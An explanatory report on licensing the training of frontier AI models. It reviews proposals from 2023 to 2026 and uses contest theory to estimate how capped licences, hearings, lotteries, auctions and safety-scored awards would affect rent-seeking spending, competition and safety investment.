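# Licensing frontier AI training: effects on competition, wasted resources and safety investment

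## What a training licence is and which proposals limit the number

A training licence is official permission that a firm must have to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model above a set threshold. Governments already license other dangerous work, such as flying passengers, running nuclear power stations, selling new drugs and opening banks. Since 2023 researchers, legislators and the heads of some AI companies have proposed something similar for the most powerful AI models. Most of them want a regulator to check that each developer is safe. A regulator could also limit the number of developers. Firms would then spend money competing for licences, and the winners would have fewer rivals. Economists have studied for decades, mostly in other industries, how much firms spend in such contests, how much of that is wasted and whether any of it could pay for safety work instead.

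### Frontier models and the points where a licence can apply

The proposals concern frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines these as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon and evading human control.

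The word "could" in that definition matters because a regulator has to grant or refuse permission to train before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The regulator therefore needs something it can measure in advance, usually the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP recurs in the proposals. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a computing threshold only as a first filter, and concede that their definition is too imprecise for a statute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power still has practical advantages, because officials can detect chips, count them and restrict who gets them, which is much harder with data or algorithms, and because very few companies control the key steps in making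 chips.

A licence can apply when a developer acquires computing power, when it trains a model, and when it releases the model. Smith (2024) gives the example of Microsoft and OpenAI in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres in which OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model and another to offer it to customers. A regulator could also combine these into a single licence, or license only one stage. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, has published a proposal for the computing stage that would require permission to assemble a large number of advanced chips.

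Licensing only the release of a model would be closest to how governments regulate drugs. Smith objects that a rival state could steal a powerful model trained in a poorly secured data centre before its developer considers releasing it. Anderljung and colleagues add that developers often use a model internally, or test it on a small scale, well before they offer it widely.

If a regulator limits the number of licences, the stage at which it does so also affects how much unsuccessful applicants have already spent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A firm that fails to get a training licence can keep most of that money. If the limit applied at release, every unsuccessful applicant would already have built a model it could not sell.

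### Capped and uncapped licensing

Suppose that eight firms apply for training licences and six meet the safety standard. Under uncapped licensing, the regulator issues six licences. The other two firms can fix their faults and apply again, and one firm's success does not reduce another's chances. Under capped licensing, the law limits the number of licences. If the limit is three, the regulator must turn away three firms that met the standard. It therefore also needs an award rule, which is a method of choosing among qualified firms, such as a hearing, a lottery, an auction or a score. Each applicant gains by outdoing the others because meeting the standard no longer guarantees a licence.

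A fairly good legal test for telling capped from uncapped systems is whether a firm that meets the standard has a right to a licence. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat limits on AI development, advises regulators to specify what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when it begins. The entitlement could begin once the developer meets the standard in an uncapped system, but only once the licence is awarded in a capped one.

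A cap on licences has an effect only if it is lower than the number of firms that would otherwise qualify. The Carnegie Endowment counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States in 2025. A cap of three would have excluded some of them immediately, while a cap of twelve would have excluded none, at least until the value of a licence attracted new applicants.

### The proposals from 2023 to 2026

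The idea reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that an American or global agency license the most powerful systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). Licensing and testing would cover the "development and release of AI models above a threshold of capabilities" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). The need for a licence would therefore depend on what a model can do, and the reported proposal did not limit how many firms could hold one. Altman had become less enthusiastic by the next such appearance, in May 2025. Fortune (2025) found that testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023, as it emphasised American innovation and avoiding a "silly mistake".

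In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues described how licensing could work. A deployment licence would go to any developer that showed it met a set of safety standards, and would last as long as the developer complied. They thought a development licence might be a useful complement, and it might require a firm to protect its models from theft and assess risks before each new training run. They do not specify a number of licences, and even suggest that the government could subsidise smaller organisations so that the cost of compliance does not keep them out. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities and was potentially too burdensome for the models of that time. Two months later Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework with a licensing regime for advanced models. Smith, who discusses the framework, worries that overbroad rules could lock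 in a handful of powerful companies, which suggests that the aim was not a small fixed number of licences.

The most detailed scheme of 2024 is Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which borrows from the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft types. A firm planning a training run above a large computing threshold would first need a Training Authorization. Its application would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's capabilities would develop and show that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. During supervised training, the regulator and the firm would list the requirements for release and design an experiment to test each one. The scheme does not limit how many firms could pass. Salvador counts it as an advantage that few models would need review, but that is because they are so expensive to train. The campaign group ControlAI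 has a three-tier plan that requires a training licence above 10^25 FLOP, and it also allows a developer that meets the safety requirements to proceed.

The proposals of 2025 mostly add means of enforcement. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight be allowed to train risky frontier systems or gather the chips for them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would refuse to take part in a very large training run without a cryptographic licence, which an authority would grant to a developer that had passed an audit. The licence could expire, so the authority could withdraw permission by not renewing it. Mark and Scher discuss government approval for training a model, publishing its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and opening it to outside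 users. None of these proposals fixes the number of licences. The main requirement of Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill falls short of licensing. Developers would have to disclose their most advanced systems to a federal evaluation programme before deployment, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains.

The 2026 proposals also set no limit on the number of licences. In June Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that government should be able to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would require federal authorisation to develop advanced models after an initial pause, but the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions rules and model reviews and no quota. The AI Futures Project's *How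 to pace the US frontier* targets the date when models above a given level of capability appear.

### How licences could become scarce without a quota

None of these proposals sets an explicit quota, the most obvious way to make licences scarce. But a licensing system with no quota can still leave qualified firms without permission to train.

One way to limit the number of frontier models is to cap the total computation used to train them. If a government allowed 4 × 10^26 FLOP of frontier training a year and a competitive model took 10^26, developers could train at most four such models, even though the government had not chosen that number. Salvador reports that the computation used in training has grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. At that pace, a year later the same cap would allow at most one competitive model. A fixed cap therefore allows fewer competitive models over time,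 unless officials keep raising it or developers learn to train them with less computation.

A limit on the size of each training run does not limit how many firms can train models. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP per run, with registration above 10^25, and any number of firms could train models just below that limit without using up one another's allowance. Limits on how many chips a developer may link together have a similar aim, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that developers may get around them by spreading one training run over several clusters. It therefore recommends them only alongside measures that track or limit total computing use over time. A limit on total use would be a form of rationing. Sanders's bill of March 2026 for a moratorium on new data centres (U.S. Congress, 2026) would have a related effect, because it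 would slow growth in the supply of computing power. A government could also make shares of a ceiling tradable, an approach that *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) explores.

Belfield's plan falls between the proposals that limit the number of licences and those that don't. Advanced chips are in short supply, and Belfield would give access to the latest ones only to developers that join the regulatory scheme. Even if the regulator licensed every developer that accepted oversight, there might not be enough chips for all of them, and licensed developers would then compete for chips.

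The other way licensing can limit the number of training runs is through the regulator's capacity to assess them. Belfield observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each only once or twice a year. Combined with the Carnegie Endowment's figure of five to ten firms, this implies between five and twenty runs a year in the United States. If the regulator had only enough specialists to assess six, it would in effect cap the number at six, whatever the statute said.

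This assumes, however, that a firm must wait until the assessment is finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework with the opposite default. A federal testing body, CAISI, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. With too few assessors, more models could be released without a finished evaluation. American drug law once worked in much the same way. Salvador recounts that the act of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress raised this to 180 in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. A shortage of staff therefore makes licences scarce only where a firm cannot proceed without the regulator's approval.

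Officials' discretion can have the same effect even when there is no shortage of staff. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* distinguishes a general rule built into every chip from a licence that an authority must sign for a particular training run. A general rule treats all developers alike, so whoever writes it cannot easily single one out, but an authority that signs individual licences can. If it signs for two developers and keeps a third waiting, with no published standard to explain the difference, the third faces a cap it cannot see and has good reason to spend money finding out what would please the officials. The American approvals of 2026 raise this possibility in practice.

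No government appears to run a capped training licence as of December 2026, and the United States has no training licence at all. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the Sanders–Casar bill remains in committee in both chambers, and that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. The European Union has the AI Act, which Belfield treats as a beginning from which a full regime for frontier models might grow. Any estimate of how AI developers would compete for a fixed number of licences therefore has to come from theory or from other settings.

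### Rent and what firms spend to get it

The theory starts from rent, which in economics means profit above what the same money and effort could earn elsewhere. Here it is the extra profit a firm earns from a licence because other firms are kept out. Competition ordinarily erodes such profits. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), an economic model of a world in which AI does most work, treats the AI industry's rent as the markup left after competition. This markup shrinks as more providers enter and as open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up. A cap stops new providers from entering but does not necessarily stop open-weight or foreign models, so the rent from a licence would depend on how well the regulator could keep unlicensed models out of the market.

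Uncapped licences can also give their holders some rent if the standard is expensive to meet and discourages newcomers. But a newcomer attracted by large profits can still pay to comply and enter the market, which limits those profits. Under a binding cap, a newcomer has to take a licence from another firm.

Rent-seeking is spending resources to obtain a rent rather than to produce something of value. Lobbyists' fees are the usual example. Another is the work of preparing a thousand-page application that has no use after the regulator decides. Rent dissipation is the share of the licences' total value that applicants use up in competing for them. Suppose three licences are each worth $2 billion in rent, $6 billion in all, and the applicants, including the losers, spend $4.5 billion competing for them. Dissipation is then 75 per cent. Money that a winner pays to the treasury does not count,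 because the government can still spend it.

Safety work doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. A developer might hire a hundred security engineers purely to impress the regulator, and the public would still get better-protected models. It could just as well spend the money on improving test results that are poor measures of real danger. The case for using a licence competition to fund safety depends on how much of the spending would make models safer.

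A cap would affect how many firms apply, how much they spend, how the market works afterwards and how safe the models are. The evidence on applications and spending includes a developed mathematical theory, which economists have tested in laboratory experiments, and records from the years when American regulators gave out radio and mobile telephone licences by several methods. Evidence on competition comes from economic models of AI markets and from older limits on imports, casinos, hospitals and banks. There is least evidence on safety. It includes laboratory experiments with simplified AI races and a partial parallel with banking, where a bank with a valuable licence has something to lose by taking risks. The only evidence from AI itself is the American approvals of 2026 and what developers have disclosed about their spending.

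## Contest theory: how many firms apply and how much they spend

Economists usually model the competition for a licence as a contest in which each applicant decides how much to spend and nobody gets the money back. Gordon Tullock published the standard version in 1980. In it, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the applicants' total spending, as in a raffle where each firm buys tickets. The model treats all spending alike, whether or not it is useful.

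### One licence

Suppose that n identical firms want a single licence worth V, and that each cares only about its expected profit. If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its chance of winning is x/(x + Y), and one more dollar raises that chance by Y/(x + Y)². The firm keeps spending until the last dollar brings in exactly a dollar of expected value, which happens when V·Y/(x + Y)² = 1. Identical firms all spend the same, so Y = (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives each firm's spending:

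x = (n − 1)V/n²

Total spending is n times this, or (n − 1)V/n. Two firms competing for a licence worth $10 billion would spend $2.5 billion each, or half its value in total. Ten firms would spend only $0.9 billion each, but their total would be 90 per cent of its value. Two firms stop at half because a firm holding half the raffle tickets devalues its own tickets when it buys more. With ten firms, most of that loss falls on rivals.

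### Three licences worth $10 billion each

A capped system would probably issue more than one licence. Clark and Riis (1996), in *A multi-winner nested rent-seeking contest*, extended Tullock's model to this case. Each firm spends once. The regulator draws the first winner, with each firm's chance proportional to its spending, then removes that firm and draws again from the rest until all k licences are issued.

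A firm's spending now helps it in every draw until it wins. When all firms spend equally, each has a chance of (n − k)/n of losing every draw. If one firm raises its spending by 1 per cent, its chance of losing a draw in which m firms remain falls by about 1/m of a per cent. Adding these effects over the k draws gives the total gain, and the firm stops where a further 1 per cent of spending costs as much as it brings in. Each firm therefore spends:

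x = V · ((n − k)/n) · [1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)]

With three licences worth $10 billion each and ten applicants, the bracket is 1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8, or about 0.336. Each firm therefore spends about $2.35 billion, and all ten spend $23.5 billion, or 78 per cent of the $30 billion at stake. Five applicants would spend more each, about $3.13 billion, but only $15.7 billion in total. Three applicants would spend nothing because each is sure of a licence, but adding just one more identical firm would raise total spending to $10.8 billion.

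Predicting total spending requires knowing how the regulator will award the licences, as well as how many it will award. The figures above assume that a firm's spending affects its chances in every draw. Clark and Riis wrote partly to correct an earlier model by Berry (1993), which implied much less waste. They showed that spending in Berry's model affects only who gets the first licence, and that the others go to the remaining firms with equal probability. Under that rule, the ten applicants in the example would spend $7 billion instead of $23.5 billion. *A partially exclusive rent-seeking contest* (Leppälä, 2021) studies a rule that fixes no number of winners in advance and rewards every firm whose performance comes within a set fraction of the best. If the regulator set that fraction so that three of the ten could expect to win, total spending would be $21 billion.

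### When anyone can apply

The analysis so far has taken the number of applicants as given. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, argued that this number hardly matters, because applicants will use up the whole rent anyway. He treated the pursuit of a monopoly as a competitive business like any other, in which firms keep spending as long as another dollar adds more than a dollar to the expected value of the monopoly. In his example, ten firms with equal chances pursue a monopoly worth $1 million, and each spends $100,000. The winner makes a large profit, but together the firms spend the full $1 million. Tullock's formula gives a similar figure of $90,000 per firm. The gap is much wider for two firms, because Tullock's formula implies that together they spend half the rent, while Posner's reasoning still implies that they spend all of it.

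Posner defended the assumption by arguing that anyone can try to get a patent, a television licence or a minimum-wage law. His argument also depends on the cost of pursuing a monopoly staying constant as more firms pursue it. For AI, that cost could rise. If only a few hundred people could write a convincing safety case for a frontier model, applicants would bid up their pay, and part of the $30 billion would become income for those specialists. The applicants would be just as badly off, but society would use up fewer resources.

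Posner also argued that spending of this kind is hard to see because most of it goes into failed attempts. The same is true in the running example with ten applicants, where the seven losers account for $16.5 billion of the $23.5 billion spent.

If applying has a fixed cost, we can calculate how many firms will apply. Suppose that entering the competition costs $100 million, whatever a firm spends afterwards, and that any number of equally capable firms could enter. With 24 applicants, each firm has a one-in-eight chance of winning a $10 billion licence, and that chance is worth $1.25 billion. Each firm spends $1.143 billion on the contest and $100 million on the application, so it expects to gain about $7 million. With a 25th applicant, each firm would expect to lose about $1 million, so only 24 apply. Together they spend $27.4 billion competing and $2.4 billion applying, which is more than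 99 per cent of the licences' combined value of $30 billion.

Raising the application cost to $1 billion would cut the number of applicants to eight, but they would still spend nearly all of the rent, with $8 billion going on applications and $21.7 billion on the contest. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, point out that if an entry cost limits the number of contestants, it should be counted in the total waste. They prove that as the entry cost per firm falls towards zero, almost all of the rent disappears, whether firms enter one after another or all at once.

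The result also holds when spending has less influence on officials' decisions. Suppose a firm's chance of winning depends on the square root of its spending. A given number of firms would then each spend half as much, which makes applying more attractive. For a single licence worth $10 billion, with an application cost of $100 million, the number of applicants rises from 10 to 50, and the extra application costs offset almost all of the saving.

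Having applicants pay the government does help. Corcoran and Karels (1985), in *Efficient rents 1 rent-seeking behavior in the long-run*, found that a lump-sum charge for taking part reduces other spending by an equal amount. If the regulator added a $900 million fee to the $100 million cost of applying, eight firms would apply and pay $7.2 billion in fees. They would use up about $22.5 billion, compared with $29.8 billion without the fee. That is a modest improvement for a fee that would put off most start-ups.

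### The dispute over free entry

Economists argued in the 1980s about whether free entry has this effect. Corcoran (1984), in *Long-run equilibrium and total expenditures in rent-seeking*, let the number of players vary and found that firms enter until expected profit is zero, so total spending equals the prize, as Posner had said. Tullock had recommended keeping the number of players small and making it more expensive for them to improve their chances. Corcoran agreed with the first recommendation but showed that the second reduces total spending only if entry is also restricted. Corcoran also recommended a longer delay between the spending and the payoff. If firms require a return of 15 per cent a year and receive their licences two years after spending the money, the $30 billion is worth about $22.7 billion to them, and they will not spend more than that in total.

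Corcoran and Karels pointed out that if applying costs nothing, this kind of argument implies a huge number of firms in the long run, each spending almost nothing, which they found unrealistic. A minimum stake determines the number of firms and still leads to nearly full dissipation. They also looked at contests in which spending is more decisive than in the raffle. In these, firms already in the contest may spend heavily to scare off newcomers, and most of the rent is still dissipated.

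Higgins, Shughart and Tollison (1985), in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, objected to leaving the number of contestants unexplained and found it unsatisfactory to assume that whoever grants the right would set it. In licensing, for example, if the regulator said it would consider only five applicants, firms would compete to be among the five. The paper's model has a fixed pool of potential applicants, each of which decides at random whether to enter, with a probability that makes expected profit zero. Sometimes too many enter and some lose money, and sometimes a single firm enters and wins without further effort. On average, the contest still consumes the whole rent.

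Both sides therefore expected free entry to lead to full dissipation. For AI, the more important question is whether there is free entry. Higgins and colleagues took the pool of potential applicants as given and did not analyse how a firm gets into it, which is the expensive part for frontier AI.

### How the number of licences changes spending

A looser cap can increase waste, because although firms compete less for each licence, there is more to win overall. If each licence is worth $10 billion however many there are, ten applicants spend a total of $9 billion when there is one licence and $23.5 billion when there are three. Spending peaks at $33.8 billion with six licences, then falls to zero with ten, when there is one for every firm. Leppälä reports that in Clark and Riis's model the peak always comes when the number of licences is roughly 58 to 63 per cent of the number of applicants.

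It isn't plausible, however, that a licence would be worth the same with two rivals as with eight. Clark and Riis left this open. They allowed the value of a licence to depend on the number issued, and said that the effect of more licences on spending could not be known without specifying how. The usual starting point is Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the market then sets the price. Let the price be a − bQ, where Q is total output, and let each unit cost c to produce. If k licensees each choose the output that is best given what the others produce, the price ends up (a − c)/(k + 1) above cost, and each firm produces (a − c)/(b(k + 1)). Multiplying the two gives the profit of each licensee:

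V = S/(k + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b measures the size of the market

Setting S at $160 billion keeps the running example, with three licences worth $10 billion each. The table shows what ten applicants would spend, in billions of dollars.

| Licences | Total spending if each licence is worth $10 billion | Value of one licence under Cournot competition | Total spending under Cournot competition |
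|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 17.8 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 23.5 | 10.0 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 28.7 | 6.4 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 32.3 | 4.4 | 14.3 |
| 6 | 33.8 | 3.3 | 11.0 |
| 7 | 32.9 | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 28.6 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 9 | 19.3 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

Under Cournot competition, every added licence reduces total spending. Firms spend the most competing for a single licence because a monopoly is so valuable, and each new licensee reduces the total rent. The same is true with free entry, where spending comes close to the total value of the licences, which is $40 billion for one licence, $30 billion for three and about $20 billion for six. A tight cap therefore raises prices for customers and makes firms waste more competing for licences.

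The Cournot formula leaves out fixed costs, which are very large in AI. If each licensee also had to spend $2 billion on training, every value in the third column would fall by that amount, and an eighth licence would not be worth having. A cap of eight or more would then have no effect. The formula also leaves out competition from unlicensed and foreign models, which would reduce S.

### Few firms, strong incumbents and discouraged applicants

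The theory tends to predict too much spending. Leppälä describes the Tullock paradox, a long-standing puzzle about why measured spending on rent-seeking is usually small compared with the rents. Economists' proposed explanations include limited entry, differences between contestants and risk aversion. At least the first two clearly apply to frontier AI.

The free-entry example has 24 applicants, more than frontier AI could supply at present. The Carnegie Endowment's count of five to ten American frontier developers gives a more realistic range, from $15.7 billion for five applicants to $23.5 billion for ten. With five, each would expect to make about $2.8 billion after paying the application cost, but only because no other firm can apply. A sixth firm could expect to gain about $1.8 billion by joining the contest. It would therefore be willing to become a frontier developer if doing so cost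 less than $1.8 billion more than the ability to develop frontier AI was worth to it apart from the contest. Some large technology companies might well be in that position. By Cornes and Hartley's reasoning, what such a company spent solely to qualify would also count as dissipation.

Having few applicants also reduces total spending only if spending slightly more makes a firm slightly more likely to win. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, studied contests in which the biggest spender always wins. A rival could beat any fixed amount by spending a dollar more, so firms choose how much to spend at random. Two firms competing for a $10 billion licence would each pick an amount between zero and $10 billion, with every amount equally likely. On average they would spend $5 billion each, which together equals the licence's full value,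 whereas the two firms in Tullock's model together spend half of it. About half the time, their combined spending would exceed the licence's value. This is why *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* distinguishes overspending in a particular contest from overspending on average. Hillman and Samet found that risk-averse contestants spend less, and that a minimum outlay also lowers spending because sometimes nobody enters.

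Differences between firms usually reduce the waste. If an incumbent knows the regulator's staff so well that each of its dollars is as persuasive as three of a newcomer's, Cornes and Hartley's formula for two unequal rivals implies that the two would use up 37.5 per cent of a single licence's value, compared with 50 per cent for equal rivals. Each would spend $1.9 billion, and the incumbent would win three times out of four. But this effect depends on having few strong firms. Cornes and Hartley show that if there are many firms of the strongest type, the weaker ones drop out and the strong ones use up the rent competing with each other.

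A newcomer may also stay out because a licence is worth less to it, perhaps because it has no customers or no data centre yet. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) sets out the equilibrium of Tullock's contest when contestants value the prize differently, including the point at which the weaker ones stop spending. If the other applicants spend X in total, a newcomer's first dollar buys it a chance of about 1/X, so it gains from spending that dollar only if it values the licence at more than X. Five incumbents competing for one licence worth $10 billion to each of them would spend $8 billion in total. A newcomer that valued the licence at $7 billion would therefore stay out, even though it might have been a good developer.

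With three licences drawn one after another, the same calculation puts the newcomer's threshold at $4 billion instead of $8 billion. Besides offering fewer licences, a tight cap therefore discourages weaker applicants more than a loose one does. Their absence saves some spending but leaves the regulator with fewer applicants to choose from.

### Contests with several stages and repeated attempts

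Licensing procedures rarely consist of a single decision. Salvador's certification scheme, for example, has several stages, and a capped version might compare applicants at each one. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) study contests like this, where two players fight a sequence of battles and a rule decides the overall winner from the results. They prove that the players' spending never uses up the full value of the prize if the contest can end after a finite number of battles.

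In a best-of-three contest for one $10 billion licence, where each stage works like Tullock's raffle, two identical firms each spend $1.64 billion on the first stage. The winner then needs one more win and the loser needs two, so in the second stage the leader spends $1.41 billion and the other firm only $0.47 billion. The leader has a three-in-four chance of winning that stage and the licence. Otherwise, each firm spends $2.5 billion on a deciding stage. Total spending averages $6.4 billion, more than the $5 billion they would spend in a single round, so splitting a procedure into stages does not necessarily save money. The total is still well below $10 billion because, after the first stage, the firm that is behind has little chance of winning and spends less, which lets the leader spend less too.

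Making the contest longer does not remove this effect. In a tug-of-war, where a firm must get a certain number of wins ahead, total spending stays below a fixed share of the prize however large the required lead. Deng and colleagues attribute this to rules that count past wins but ignore their order, so that early success keeps its value. Total spending can approach the full value of the prize if a lead is easy to lose, as in a contest that requires many consecutive wins or a tug-of-war that sometimes returns to the start at random. By the same reasoning, if a regulator added up each firm's scores over the years, spending would fall once one firm was clearly ahead. Firms would have reason to keep spending if the regulator reopened the competition regularly or if new training methods kept wiping out the leaders' advantage.

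Applicants may also be able to make several attempts before they submit anything. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models firms that pay for each attempt, see how good the result is, and decide whether to stop. The firm with the best result wins. With no limit on attempts, the firms together spend exactly the value of the prize, however many firms there are. Total spending stays the same if the prize money is divided among several winners, as long as the last-placed firm gets nothing. In the running example, if an attempt cost $100 million, five applicants would make 60 attempts each on average and spend the full $30 billion, almost twice as much as in Clark and Riis's model.

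If a regulator limited each of the five firms to three attempts, they could spend at most $1.5 billion on attempts in total, and the winners would keep most of the rent. The regulator could do this by testing only a few versions of each firm's model, though it would have trouble stopping firms from running similar tests privately first. Ozdenoren and Erkurt mention AI laboratories that tune model architectures as a case similar in spirit to theirs, except that a better model earns its developer more even if it doesn't beat everyone else's. Firms would therefore have made some of the 60 attempts even without a licence to compete for, and only the rest would count as rent-seeking.

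## Award rules in theory: hearings, lotteries, auctions and safety scores

The award rule determines what firms spend money on to win a license. The public gets something different from $100 million spent on lawyers for a hearing, on an auction payment to the treasury, or on engineers who raise a firm's safety score by making its models harder to misuse.

### Transfers and waste

A payment that only moves money from one owner to another is a transfer. If a firm pays the treasury $9 billion for a licence, the firm loses $9 billion and the public gains it. Spending is wasteful when it uses up labour, computing power or materials that could have produced something of value. If the firm instead spends $9 billion on preparing an application, it loses the same amount but nobody gains $9 billion, because the people it hired would otherwise have done useful work.

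Many payments, such as those to the scarce specialists applicants would compete to hire, are part waste and part transfer. If a lawyer who could earn $500 an hour elsewhere charges $2,000 an hour for licence work, only the $500 measures useful work given up, and the other $1,500 is a transfer. High fees can still cause waste later if they lead more people to train as licensing lawyers.

The table compares four award rules in the running example of three licences worth $10 billion each. Ten firms apply, and each pays $100 million to take part. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

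| Award rule | Applicants' total outlay | Paid to the state | Used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative hearing | 24.5 | 0 | 24.5 |
| Lottery with one ticket per firm | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Auction | 28.0 | 27.0 | 1.0 |
| Safety-scored award | 24.5 | 0 | 24.5, minus the value of the safety work |

The figures for the hearing and the safety-scored award assume that spending works as it does in Tullock's raffle. Free entry would increase the waste, but applicants won't knowingly waste more than the award rule leaves for the winners. In this example, an auction leaves the winners about $3 billion, while the other rules leave them the full $30 billion.

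### Hearings and lotteries

In a comparative hearing, firms spend money on persuasion by hiring lawyers, former officials and expert witnesses, and by commissioning studies that make them look good. With free entry, 24 firms apply and together spend nearly the whole $30 billion. The state receives none of this money and has to pay its own staff to read the submissions.

Some persuasion is useful, because a firm that pays for an honest test of its security gives officials information they need. Officials at a hearing can also consider the danger to the public, which does not affect the result of a lottery. But each applicant chooses which facts to present, and ten rival studies cost more than one that the regulator commissions itself. Applicants can also win a hearing by making promises that are expensive to keep, so the regulator would have to write those promises into the licence and be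 willing to withdraw it if the firm breaks them.

In a lottery, applicants gain nothing by trying to persuade the regulator. Each of n applicants has an equal chance at the $30 billion prize, so an application is worth $30 billion divided by n on average, and firms keep applying until that equals the cost of an application. At $100 million per application, 300 firms apply. If the regulator cuts the cost to $1 million to help small firms, 30,000 apply. Either way, firms spend $30 billion on applications, all of it wasted unless the cost is a fee paid to the state.

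The number of firms applying for a licence to train frontier models could reach 300 if the winner were allowed to resell it. Belfield considers only a few companies capable of such training, and a licence is worthless to any other firm unless that firm can sell it. Resale would make a lottery ticket valuable even to investors who have never trained a model. If the regulator banned resale and admitted only capable developers, ten of them would spend $1 billion in total, as in the table.

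A closed lottery is very cheap only if firms can't file extra applications or spend money to get into the draw. If they could file extra applications through subsidiaries at $100 million each, the lottery would become Tullock's raffle in practice, and the ten firms would spend $23.5 billion on about 235 applications. An eleventh firm that qualified for the draw would win $2.7 billion on average, so it would be willing to spend nearly that much on qualifying. A lottery also picks badly, because the most careful of the ten developers has the same 30 per cent chance of winning as the most reckless.

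### Auctions

Suppose the regulator sells the licences to the three highest bidders, who each pay the highest losing bid. A firm can then do no better than bid what a licence is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If the three winners value a licence at $10 billion each and the next firm values it at $9 billion, the state receives $27 billion. Each winner gains $1 billion, before the cost of bidding.

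Bidders still pay accountants, lawyers and banks. At $100 million each, ten bidders spend $1 billion. A firm that doesn't yet know how its valuation will compare with the others' has a three-in-ten chance of gaining $1 billion, so bidding is worth the $100 million. More firms might enter if they could, but all the bidders together would not expect to spend more than the $3 billion that the winners keep. The auction saves so much because it takes away most of the rent that firms would otherwise spend money competing for.

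The auction can fail when there are few bidders. If only three qualified firms bid for the three licences, there would be no losing bid to set the price, and they would pay nothing unless the regulator had set a reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell. The regulator would also have to limit each firm to one licence. Under the Cournot assumptions, a firm that already held two licences would pay up to $22.2 billion for the third, because buying it would turn a two-firm market into a monopoly. A newcomer could expect to earn only $17.8 billion with the same licence, so it would be outbid.

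An auction bid reflects the profit a firm expects, which leaves out any harm to outsiders. Suppose a careful developer would earn $8 billion after spending $2 billion on safeguards, while a careless one would skip them and earn $10 billion. The careless firm wins the auction, even if its model would cause an extra $5 billion of expected damage to other people. Making firms liable for damage would help with small accidents but much less with a catastrophe, because a firm can't pay out more than it owns.

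*Resourced Authority* (2026) designs a market-like mechanism for governing AI agents already in use. For a similar reason, it excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, where it considers a market inappropriate and says that a safety limit set from outside must take priority. For training licences, this would mean admitting to the auction only firms that had already met a safety standard. The auction would then choose among those firms, but it wouldn't give them any reason to exceed the standard.

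Auctions also work badly when some bidders are short of capital. A start-up that could earn $10 billion with a licence, but can borrow only $4 billion, loses to an established company that would earn $6 billion. The regulator could let winners pay later out of their profits. Firms would then bid higher, because they would not have to pay if they went bankrupt, and the regulator might not collect all of the promised $27 billion.

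Finally, an auction gives the government a financial reason to issue few licences. If bidding captured all of the rent, a single licence would bring in $10 billion more than three by the Cournot figures, so a finance ministry that looked only at revenue would prefer to sell a monopoly.

### An auction in which firms bid with safety work

Awarding licences by safety score keeps the spending in the industry and is meant to make it useful. If firms can improve their chance of a licence only by making their models safer, the $23.5 billion that ten firms spend on competing will pay for safety work. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics of a related scheme for approving finished models.

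The regulator first announces a minimum safety score, a deadline and a premium for models that do especially well, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Each firm decides how much to spend on its model's safety and submits the model. It can't recover the money whatever the result, so this is an all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids. The regulator tests the models, rejects those below the minimum and approves the rest. It then pairs the approved models at random and gives the premium to the one with the higher score in each pair.

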